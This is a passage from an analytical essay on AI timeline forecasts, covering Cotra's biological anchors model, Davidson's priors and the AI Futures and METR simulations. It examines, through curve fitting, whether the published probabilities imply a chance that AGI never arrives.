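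The model gives probabilities of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median is 2052. The calculation stops at 2100, and the model reaches 90% some time after that. The remaining 22% follows from assumptions about computers and budgets, not from respondents' judgments as in the surveys, so most of it can be traced to particular assumptions.

### From brains to dates

The model measures computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Nobody knew how many FLOP training a transformative system would take, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. One is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Another is the computation all animal brains together have performed since the first neurons evolved.

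The other four start from the brain's speed and work out the cost of training a neural network to match it:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the network performs for each second of its own experience, about 10^16 FLOP, or ten times the central estimate for a human brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and K·P^α is the number of examples needed to set them, with α around 0.8. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. This may be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months or years for learning a difficult new skill.

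Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long versions, which together span one second to about 30 years. The remaining anchor assumes a long horizon but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Each anchor gives a broad distribution and is weighted by the probability that it describes the workable route that needs the least compute.

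| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Most that better algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain over one lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 100 times |
| Network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 100 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 1,000 times |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 1,000 times |
| Network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 100,000 times |
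| More than any of these | 10% | not estimated | not estimated |

The model then uses three trends to turn the requirement into dates, as Epoch AI's guide to it, *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, explains. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to the limits in the last column. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, and then grows with that economy at about 3% a year.

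For each year, the model estimates how much computation a developer could buy. The probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below this amount. Only the requirement is treated as uncertain, because the calculation uses a single best guess for each trend.

### Where the 22% comes from

Cotra put 10% on the possibility that training would need more computation than even the evolution anchor predicts. The model cannot estimate how much more, so Cotra assumed that in this case nobody would develop TAI before the end of the century. Nearly half of the model's 22% probability of no TAI by 2100 is therefore an input rather than a result. This 10% is the closest the model comes to a probability that TAI never arrives, but the assumption covers only the years to 2100, and Cotra describes it as somewhat conservative.

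The 10% is low because evolution was so inefficient. By Cotra's estimate, our ancestors together performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP every second. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with about 10^23 FLOP in total. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar would be about as capable as the first tiny creatures with neurons. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

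Raising the weight on this outcome from 10% to 25%, and scaling the other weights down to match, would lower the probability by 2100 from 78% to 65% and move the median from 2052 to the early 2060s. Removing this outcome and scaling the other weights up would make the median only about three years earlier.

The other 12 points come from anchors that the model covers but whose compute requirements are still out of reach in 2100. A rough calculation, not Cotra's, shows which ones. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If the price of compute falls a millionfold, a dollar will buy 10^23 FLOP. An economy the size of the 2020 US economy, growing at 3% a year, would be worth more than $220 trillion by 2100. If a training run can cost at most 1% of that, or about $2.2 trillion, the largest affordable run is about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

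By then, better algorithms have cut the evolution anchor's median from 10^41 to 10^36, which is still five times more than is affordable, so more than half of that anchor's weight is missing from the 78%. The long-horizon network's median has dropped to an affordable 10^34, but part of its upper tail remains out of reach. These two shortfalls, together with smaller tails from the other anchors, plausibly make up the 12 points.

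The ceiling on hardware progress matters most to the 78% figure. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, it would halve 32 times by 2100 and fall by a factor of four billion, but the ceiling limits the fall to a factor of a million. Without the ceiling, the largest affordable training run would be nearly 10^39 FLOP, far above the evolution anchor's median, and the model's probability for 2100 would be close to 90%.

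The ceilings also explain why the curve flattens. Spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s if it doubles every two years until then. Algorithms reach theirs between about 2040 and the mid-2050s, and hardware around 2070. The model slows these trends gradually instead of stopping them abruptly, but they level off in the same order. After that, only economic growth makes larger training runs affordable, and at 3% a year a budget takes 78 years to grow tenfold.

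Between 2020 and 2050, the three trends together close a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for the medium-horizon network, but they close only about three more in the following fifty years. The probability rises by 47 points in the first period and 31 in the second.

None of this required a belief that TAI might never arrive. Hadshar quotes a passage in which Cotra expects the model to overstate the probability of TAI in the very near term, since data, testing or regulation could delay it even if the computation is affordable. In the long run, such as around 2075, Cotra expects the model to understate the probability, because researchers will probably have found an entirely different route by then. Cotra's own probability that TAI would not arrive by 2100 was therefore presumably below 22%. The model also leaves out wars, bans and other events that could halt AI research.

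### Four curves through the published numbers

A reader who saw only the published probabilities might still suspect that they include some chance of AGI never arriving. The calculations below, which are not Cotra's, measure time from 2020. A lognormal curve through the first two points, with a median of 32 years and σ = 0.83, gives 87% by 2100, nine points above the model's 78%. A different lognormal, multiplied by π = 0.84, passes through all three points.

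| Curve | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Median | 2200 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 8% | 47% | 87% | 2052 | 98% | 0% |
| Lognormal with π = 0.84 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 84% | 16% |
| Weibull with π = 0.78 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 78% | 22% |
| Fréchet | 8% | 47% | 77% | 2052 | 90% | 0% |

The second row has a conditional median of 2047, five years before the unconditional median. It reaches 10% in 2031, which matches the published date. The model does not necessarily imply a 16% chance that TAI never arrives.

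But the Weibull curve in the third row fits just as well and puts the whole residual on "never". The Fréchet curve in the last row, a standard distribution with a very long tail, is

F(t) = exp(−(23.2/t)^1.10).

This distribution has only two parameters and no never share, meaning it assigns no probability to AGI never arriving. When fitted to the first two figures, it comes within a percentage point of the third. The evidence for a never share was that a lognormal fits badly, and this proper distribution removes that evidence by fitting well. The last three rows cover never shares from 0% to 22%, the full range allowed by a forecast of 78% by 2100, and all of them agree with the published median.

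### The same model with other inputs

A better test is to change the model's inputs and see how the apparent probability of "never" changes. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar used superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as inputs. The superforecasters expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Hadshar kept the anchors and their weights the same.

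In the table below, the "aggressive" and "conservative" rows use the ends of a 90% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median predictions. The last column gives the 2100 value of a lognormal drawn through the first two probabilities, and is not from Hadshar.

| Inputs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Residual | Lognormal's value for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 47% | 78% | 22% | 87% |
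| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | 29% | 69% |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 53% |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | 69% | 24% |

With the median inputs, the residual grows from 22% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind about whether TAI is possible. The never share disappears because the model is above the lognormal in all three superforecaster rows, so multiplying the lognormal by a π below 1 would make the fit worse. Rounding makes the predictions in the last column imprecise, especially in the bottom row, but none of the three rows needs a never share.

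This is because slow trends don't reach the ceilings before 2100. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million. If that spending doubled every 8.4 years, it would be less than $20 billion by the end of the century, about a hundredth of the limit, and the curve would still be climbing. With Cotra's faster trends, the curve flattens within the century, which leads to a 16% chance of never in a lognormal refit.

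Actual progress has since been faster than either set of inputs assumed. Hadshar reported in 2023 that the most expensive training run had already exceeded the superforecasters' prediction for 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the model with Epoch AI data for 2020 to 2025. "Effective compute", which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the model's forecast of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 140,000 instead of about 600.

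Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices held up fairly well. Most of the error came from the forecast of algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten puts at 200% a year, against the 30% Cotra expected. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, an easier problem on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Cotra had also said that the algorithms forecast got the least work of any part of the model.

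That error affects the residual as well as the dates. Algorithms that become three times as efficient every year improve by a factor of about 240 in five years, whereas the model allowed a factor of 100 for the entire century for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. The two measures are not quite the same, since nobody has yet measured progress on training a transformative model. But algorithmic progress had probably passed the model's limit for 2100 by 2025, which casts doubt on the other limits that flatten the curve.

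If the growth rates had been the only error, the corrected curve would rise much earlier but level off at about the same height. This is because the probability that AGI has not arrived by 2100 depends mainly on where the trends stop, not how fast they run. Astral Codex Ten cites a recalculation by John Crox, who put Epoch's growth rates into a 2023 extension of the model that also lets AI speed up its own development. This moved the predicted date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. Newer simulation models also start from measured trends.

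### Cotra's later dates and Epoch's review

Cotra moved to shorter timelines well before the data was available. In August 2022 the new estimates were 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that Cotra had lowered the bar to AI that could automate most AI research, which Cotra thought could quickly produce everything else.

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research and development by the end of December, and a 5% chance of an AI that outdoes the leading human expert in every domain (the full list is on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra writes). A few weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra kept the 10% and called full automation much more likely within three to five years. Neither set of predictions includes a probability for 2100, so there is no residual to interpret.

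The 2022 update has no figure for 2100 either, but Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts does. It lists Cotra's personal view as 15% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 97% by 2100. The 97% almost certainly comes from the gamma curve that Epoch used to fill gaps. It leaves 3% for arrival after 2100 or never, compared with 22% in Cotra's model.

Cotra's stated dates suggest a slower rise late in the century. Her probability goes from 50% in 2040 to 60% in 2050, an increase equal to a fifth of the probability that remained in 2040. If each of the next five decades also took away a fifth of what remained, 13% would be left in 2100. More would be left if the pace kept falling, and Cotra did expect progress to slow once spending could no longer grow quickly. As with the Samotsvety forecasts, a gamma curve can't easily fit that pattern.

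Epoch's staff gave the biological anchors model half the total weight among five formal models. Their weighted average is 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089. Recomputing the average from the printed probabilities and weights gives 51% for 2100, not 54%. That three-point difference is enough to move the median by nearly a decade, because the average crosses 50% so close to 2100.

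The review also gives 3022 as the year the average reaches 90%, a date that can only come from extending the models far past their horizons. If Cotra's curve stayed at 78%, the average could never exceed 89%, because half of the remaining 22% would be missing from it.

### Davidson's priors: a large residual and an explicit never share

Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, from a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, has the second-highest weight in Epoch's review, 28%, and leaves most of its probability for after 2100. The report defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Its central estimates for the probability of AGI are 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

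Davidson deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into the field and that AGI had not arrived. The results are a starting point, to be revised with further evidence. They are far too low as a current forecast, given how much AI has improved since 2021, but they show how a residual can be large without implying much about whether AGI will ever arrive.

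The method treats each year of research as a trial that might have produced AGI. The oldest rule for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, which Davidson rejects as far too high.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a much smaller number, 1 in 300 in the central case. The chance of success after n failures becomes 1/(300 + n), and the probability that AGI arrives within m years of 2020 works out at

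F(m) = m/(363 + m).

This gives the 4% by 2036 that Open Philanthropy reports for calendar years. Other versions count trials by the number of researchers or the amount of computation, and give higher values because both were growing quickly. The central 8% comes from a weighted mixture.

The calendar-year curve eventually approaches 100%, because its hazard falls slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t. But it only reaches 18% in 2100, 50% around 2383 and 90% around 5290. On this curve alone, all of the 82% remaining in 2100 is probability of a later arrival.

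Davidson then added a never share explicitly. The central and high estimates start with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, and the low estimate starts with 20%. These are the probabilities for 1956, and every year without AGI raises them. The calculation for a mixture of the calendar-year rule and the 10%, which is simpler than Davidson's full model, goes as follows. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 299/363, or 82%. If it is impossible, failure is certain. The probability of impossibility in 2020 is then

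0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82) = 12%.

In this mixture, π is 88%, and the probability of AGI by 2100 is 16%. Only 12 of the remaining 84 percentage points represent "never". They hardly affect the near-term figures but move the median from about 2383 to about 2496.

Even when an analyst explicitly assigns a probability to AGI never arriving, readers can't identify it from the probabilities given for particular dates. Suppose a second analyst is certain that AGI is possible but gives it a 1 in 360 chance of arriving in the first year instead of 1 in 300.

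| | By 2036 | By 2100 | By 2200 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance 1 in 300, if AGI is possible | 3.7% | 16% | 29% | 12% |
| First-year chance 1 in 360, AGI certainly possible | 3.6% | 16% | 30% | 0% |

The two forecasts differ by at most about one percentage point over the next two centuries. The 10% in Davidson's table of inputs distinguishes them.

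## The AI Futures and METR models: simulations of 2025 and 2026 with long tails

Unlike Cotra's model, which started from the human brain, newer models start from measurements of what AI systems can already do. The most detailed of them is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses very quickly. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, used the model to estimate a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. This long tail doesn't show that Lifland doubts the milestone will ever arrive, because a slow-tailed distribution that eventually reaches 100% fits the three dates about as well as one that leaves some probability for never.

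### From task lengths to a date

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. This is much narrower than HLMI, and the group expects it to come before AGI.

The model's dates depend on a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons have been doubling every few months, so the simplest forecast extends that trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. Nobody knows how long that is. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, gave a median guess of three years of human work, while Lifland's was 125 years.

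The model then adjusts the trend. Growth in computing power and staff will probably slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and money, which delays the milestone. AI that helps with AI research brings it forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also take less progress than the one before.

The model tracks effective compute, which is computation multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI automates a larger share of coding, which speeds up research. Faster research improves the software, which raises effective compute further. The model uses the extrapolated time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

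Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the group runs the model many times, drawing new values from probability distributions each time. Every run that reaches the milestone yields a date, and the group sorts these dates to get the forecast's percentiles. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, says that one input alone, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049.

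The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. In August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again and added two alternatives to the time horizon: one based on AI companies' revenue, and one based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

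A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Doubling the doubling time or raising the required uplift to 1,000 would make the date later, but the formula cannot give "never" as an answer as long as growth continues and the requirement is finite.

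### Runs that have not finished

A simulation has to end at some year, and some runs may not have reached the milestone by then. The AI Futures Project mentions in a footnote that runs go "into the 2050s and onward", but the announcement doesn't give a final year or a rule for counting unfinished runs.

An analyst can count unfinished runs as later than every date in the simulation, which leaves the published percentiles correct. The analyst could instead drop them, as Müller and Bostrom dropped the "never" answers in their poll, but then the percentiles describe only the runs that finished.

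With Lifland's inputs, the model had a median in late 2030 and a 90th percentile in 2062, before any manual adjustment. If 6% of runs had not finished and the analyst had dropped them, 2062 would be only the 85th percentile of all runs (0.9 × 94%). The true 90th percentile would fall between 2062 and the end of the simulation, and the reported median would be about half a year too early. If more than 10% of runs had not finished, there would be no 90th percentile of all runs to report. Dropping unfinished runs can therefore change the late dates a good deal, but it has very little effect on the median, which is the number most people quote.

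Under either rule, most unfinished runs would reach the milestone later if the simulation continued. They are slow because their inputs grow slowly. One of the developers explained the long tail this way in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, noting that growth in computing power and labour slows in the later years of the model.

The inputs in Kwa's note, which roughly follow those of the AI Futures Model after 2030, show how strong this effect is. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth then slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. A thousandfold increase takes about seven years at the first rate and 31 at the second. A run that narrowly misses the milestone during the years of fast growth can easily take decades more to reach it.

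For milestones beyond the Automated Coder, at least one forecaster limits how long most runs can stall. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, thought the model allowed too many slow transitions from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. He gave each run a maximum length for this transition, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In three runs out of four, expert-level AI must therefore follow within ten years of the Automated Coder, even if the equations alone would have it take a century. He added the cap because the model omits the automation of hardware research and production. The cap may well be a sensible correction, but it also removes most of the runs that might have been examined for signs that AGI never arrives.

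### Lifland's tail and Kokotajlo's

Lifland adjusted the model's dates for the Automated Coder to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His December 2025 forecast had 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's median for AGI as January 2035.

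Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the start of 2026. We fitted a lognormal to the first two, which gives σ = 1.14. Its median is 4.3 times its 10th percentile, so its 90th percentile is 4.3 times its median, or 28 years. That is early 2054, three decades before Lifland's 90th percentile.

A never share closes the gap. If π = 0.915, a lognormal with a conditional median of 5.7 years and σ = 1.09 passes through all three points. A Fréchet distribution, the long-tailed curve that also fitted Cotra's numbers, comes close with no never share at all:

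F(t) = exp(−(4.15/t)^0.82).

| Curve | 10% | 50% | 90% | By 2100 | By 2200 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's forecast | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 | – | – | – |
| Lognormal | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2054 | 98% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Lognormal with π = 0.915 | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 | 91% | 91% | 8.5% |
| Fréchet | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2091 | 91% | 95% | 0% |

The Fréchet curve reaches 90% six years after Lifland's date of 2085, but it gives 89% at that date, and nobody states a probability for 2085 that precisely. The Dagum distribution, which economists use to model incomes, fits all three points exactly and still reaches 100% eventually. It has three parameters, the same number as the lognormal with a never share.

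Even if the 8.5% were a real belief, excluding it would move the median less than a year earlier, to late 2031.

Lifland's reasons for the adjustment fit a late arrival better than no arrival. Errors in a model can shift its forecast in any direction, and Lifland expected a shortage of data to lengthen timelines "a bit". Neither is a reason to think that automated coding is impossible. In January 2026 the group also listed, among the things it had believed since April 2025, that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon". The group probably didn't mean that the probability was exactly 100%, but the statement would be odd from someone who saw an 8.5% chance that AI would never even replace programmers.

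Kokotajlo's forecast, published in the same post, has a much thinner tail. He gave a 6% chance "that there's no AGI even in 2050", so his probability that AGI never arrives can be at most 6%. His median for AGI was December 2030, and he put the chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 at 9%. If that phrase refers to AGI, a lognormal distribution that matches both figures puts about 9% of the probability after 2050. This is more than the 6% he gave, so his tail can be explained without a separate probability that AGI never arrives.

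Kokotajlo's later numbers follow the same pattern. In August, the AI Futures Project's forecast page gave November 2026, October 2027 and May 2031 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder in his version of the model with the uplift method. A lognormal distribution fitted to the first two dates puts the 90th percentile around the start of 2032, slightly later than the published date. That estimate could be off by about a year because the published dates are stated only to the month.

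A mechanical refit would therefore imply that Lifland gives automated coding an 8.5% chance of never happening, while Kokotajlo gives AGI, which is harder, a zero chance of never happening. Their joint statement about AGI shows no such disagreement. They do disagree about how slow the slow cases are, probably in part because Lifland guesses that the required time horizon is 125 years and Kokotajlo guesses three.

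Halstead's August adjustment is harder to classify. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Adding only a never share would have shrunk both probabilities by the same proportion, turning 90% into 77%. If he had only expected delays, he might have stretched every waiting time by the same factor. With a lognormal distribution, a factor of about 1.4 turns 70% into 60% and 90% into 84%. His 80% is about halfway between 77% and 84%.

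His reasons do not settle it either. He said that AI systems might improve more slowly in judgement and trustworthiness than in technical skill, which could hold back the whole trend, and that unknown factors should move the median later. Both sound more like reasons to expect delay than impossibility, but in 2035 a permanent bottleneck would look the same as one that clears in 2040.

### How a threshold can produce "never"

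Kwa built METR's simpler model to check whether the AI Futures Model's conclusions held with far fewer assumptions. The METR model has eight parameters instead of 33. It does not use time horizons, and it forecasts the share of all AI research and development that AI can do, not just the share of coding.

That share, f, follows an S-shaped logistic curve in effective compute E:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v).

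E₅₀ is the effective compute (E) at which AI can do half of the work, and v sets how quickly further progress automates the rest. People do whatever AI cannot, and Kwa assumes that AI finishes its part so quickly that only the human part takes time. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the same staff can do 1/(1 − f) times as much work, which is twice as much at 50% and a hundred times as much at 99%. The extra labour speeds up software research, though by much less than a hundredfold because experiments also need computing power. Better software then raises E.

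Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Most runs show research output growing between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. But no run reaches 100% automation, because a logistic curve only approaches its upper limit. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption.

If computing power keeps growing, every simulation run eventually passes 99% automation, so the probability of never reaching that level is zero. In the same runs, the probability of never reaching 100% automation is one, and this result doesn't require assuming that any particular research task is beyond AI.

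The AI Futures Model avoids this by letting its automation curve level off above 100%, by default at 105%. The curve then crosses 100% at a finite amount of effective compute, after which every coding task is automated. Kwa calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary". The AI Futures Project argues that with a limit of exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic.

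The next table compares how many times more effective compute is needed under each shape than at 50% automation. Both shapes use the same steepness (1/v = 2.5, within Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2). Neither group made this calculation, and the AI Futures Model sets its steepness differently, so only the pattern matters.

| Share automated | Curve that levels off at 100% | Curve that levels off at 105% |
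|---|---|---|
| 90% | 240 times | 110 times |
| 99% | 98,000 times | 1,400 times |
| 99.9% | 32 million times | 2,200 times |
| 100% | never | 2,300 times |

On the first curve, each extra nine multiplies the effective compute needed by about 300, without end. On the second, the last percentage point before 100% takes a smaller increase in compute than any earlier one. The result is very sensitive to the exact ceiling. If the second curve levelled off at 101%, full automation would take about 105,000 times the effective compute, and at 100.1% about 32 million times. At 100% or below, it would never happen. Someone who wanted the AI Futures Model to allow for that outcome could draw the ceiling from a distribution in which, say, 5% of the values are 100% or lower. In at least 5% of runs, coding would then never be fully automated, however long the simulation lasted.

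Time horizons raise the same problem. A footnote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum copy of the December announcement, points out that an exponential trend never produces AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length. The horizon stays finite however many times it doubles, so there are always longer tasks. The group believes such AI will exist eventually, and this is its main argument for a trend in which each doubling takes less effort than the last.

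This example, which is not from the group, compares constant and accelerating doublings. Suppose the horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes five and a half months. Lifland's 125 years of work is about 250,000 working hours, or 18 doublings away. Reaching it takes a little over eight years at a constant pace, but just under four if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A constant pace never produces a horizon that covers tasks of any length, while the accelerating pace does so in 55 months, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total (5.5/0.1).

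One reader of the announcement objected that an infinite horizon makes no sense for a finite machine, and that an AI would be superhuman once it could reliably do a decade of work. Kokotajlo replied that an exponential trend with a lower requirement was also reasonable, and that the model allows it. On that view, too, the milestone always arrives, because an exponential trend eventually reaches any finite requirement.

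This also matters for the survey answers, because HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation. A researcher who shared Kwa's view could expect 99% of AI research to be automated in 2032 and still answer "never" to a question about all of it. The LEAP definition of AGI avoids the problem by requiring at least 90% of the tasks in each occupation. Kwa describes the world his model predicts for 2035 as "clearly transformative AI", so it matters little to someone planning for the effects of AI that the model's curve never reaches 100%.

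### Doubts that stay outside the model

Kwa concludes from these experiments that every reasonable model will show AI surpassing human researchers before 2036, except in futures where progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". He uses "a wall" to mean something like growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030, with no breakthroughs in the design of AI systems and no useful new ways for companies to spend their resources. He does not estimate the probability of either exception.

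It is indeed hard to get a late date from the model. Kwa found that even making software improvements much harder to find moves the median only to 2034. The model gives dates after 2036 only if progress becomes that hard and also translates into automation unusually slowly. But this robustness applies only to the futures the model covers. Cotra included limits on hardware, spending and algorithms in her model, and they produced much of the 22% left over in 2100. Kwa's model includes slower growth in computing power but not a complete halt, which Kwa covers only in the sentence about exceptions. The two residuals therefore differ partly because Cotra counted the same doubt inside her model and Kwa left some of it outside.

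The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. In August the group admitted that it had not thought much about the question and that some of its forecasters had been assuming no such slowdowns. It has since defined all its forecasts as conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's 2085 date comes from before this change, so the published numbers don't show whether the last 10% includes the possibility of a ban.

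Readers who want the probability of the actual outcome must now supply the missing number themselves. For example, someone who accepts Halstead's 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, but sees a 15% chance of a deliberate slowdown that delays the Automated Coder until after 2035, would lower those probabilities to 51% and 68%. The median would move to just before January 2030, and the probability that the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by January 2035 would rise from 20% to 32%. Most of that increase would probably reflect a later arrival rather than no arrival.

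## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

Reserving some probability for AGI never arriving barely changes most of the medians in the seven forecasts, but it lowers the probabilities for the distant future by 7 to 14 percentage points. In the table below, "without" means an ordinary distribution that reaches 100%, and "with" means a curve that levels off below 100% because AGI may never arrive. For the 2012–2013 poll, "without" excludes the "never" answers and "with" includes them.

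| Forecast | What it asked for | What happened to the residual | Never share tried | Median without → with | Late figure without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert poll, 2012–2013 | Years for 10%, 50%, 90%, or "never" | Dropped from the averages | "Never" counted as the latest answer | 2040 → about 2042 | 90% date: 2075 → around 2100 |
| AI Impacts 2023, HLMI | Years or probabilities | Forced into the tail | 19% | 2058 → 2057 | By 2123: 86% → 76% |
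| AI Impacts 2023, FAOL | Years or probabilities | Forced into the tail | 56% | 2145 → none | By 2123: 43% → 36% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Probability before 2100, then a date | Asked for, but merged with "after 2100" | 15% | 2057 → 2057 | By 2200: 95% → 85% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | A whole curve | Merged with "after 2199" | 10% | November 2030 → September 2031 | 75% date: October 2036 → mid-2041 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Probabilities and years | Stated by two members, then forced into the tail by a refit | 10–20% for those two | Stated directly, no change | By 2100: 89% → 82% |
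| Biological anchors, 2020 | Computing power needed and affordable | Merged with "after 2100" | 16% | 2052 → 2052 | By 2200: 98% → 84% |
| AI Futures, Lifland's Automated Coder | Simulated dates, then adjusted | In the tail, with deliberate slowdowns later kept outside the model | 8.5% | mid-2032 → mid-2032 | By 2100: 98% → 91% |

The AI Impacts rows come from curves through the averages of the fixed-years answers, so their medians differ from the published 2047 and 2116. The LEAP row uses the unconditional median instead of the published 2050.

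None of the seven cases has a published group probability that the milestone never arrives. They differ in how far their stated points reach. For HLMI, LEAP, the biological anchors and Lifland, the points lie on both sides of 50% and so fix the median. The FAOL answers stop at 25%, which leaves no median. The Metaculus median moves because the calculation assumes that forecasters ignored "never" and scales their whole curve down.

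### Why a good fit says little about "never"

The never shares for the biological anchors and for Lifland come from fitting a lognormal multiplied by π to each forecast. The curve has three parameters, and it passes through all three points that each forecast provides. Many other three-parameter curves would too, and there is no fourth point to test whether the lognormal was the right choice.

More points before the horizon would not solve this, because two curves can agree at all of them and diverge after it. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that a cure model has a unique π if G belongs to a known family, such as the gamma or the lognormal. In an AGI forecast nobody knows the family, so the analyst's choice of formula determines the estimate of π.

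A forecast point beyond the horizon would help distinguish the curves, though perhaps not much. By 2200, the curve with a never share and the long-tailed Fréchet curve without one still differ by only six percentage points for the biological anchors and four for Lifland's forecast. People who answer in multiples of five or ten can't reliably express differences that small.

In data from real patients, a heavy tail can easily take the place of a plateau. Sweeting, Rutherford and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, fitted seven common formulas to data on breast cancer patients with lower-grade tumours, followed for at most 7.3 years. "Cure" again had its statistical meaning, a return to normal death rates. Five formulas gave a cured share between 58% and 67%. The other two gave zero, including the generalised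 gamma, which fitted best. Its flexible tail produced a small, lasting excess risk of death, which looks much like a cure. The lognormal, one of the five with a cured share, fitted almost as well, scoring within 1.5 points on the AIC, a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

Statisticians have long worried about this. Farewell (1986), in *Mixture models in survival analysis*, asked in the subtitle whether such models are "worth the risk", and recommended examining the likelihood function, which shows how well each possible cured share explains the data. The equivalent function for the biological anchors numbers is nearly flat for shares from 0% to 22%. Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, repeated Farewell's warning against indiscriminate use and called for both good data and good biological evidence that some people really are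 immune. Their example is tonsil cancer, where radiation can kill every cancer cell and most recurrences come within a known period. AGI forecasters have arguments for and against impossibility, but they don't have a known period within which AGI would most likely arrive if it were possible.

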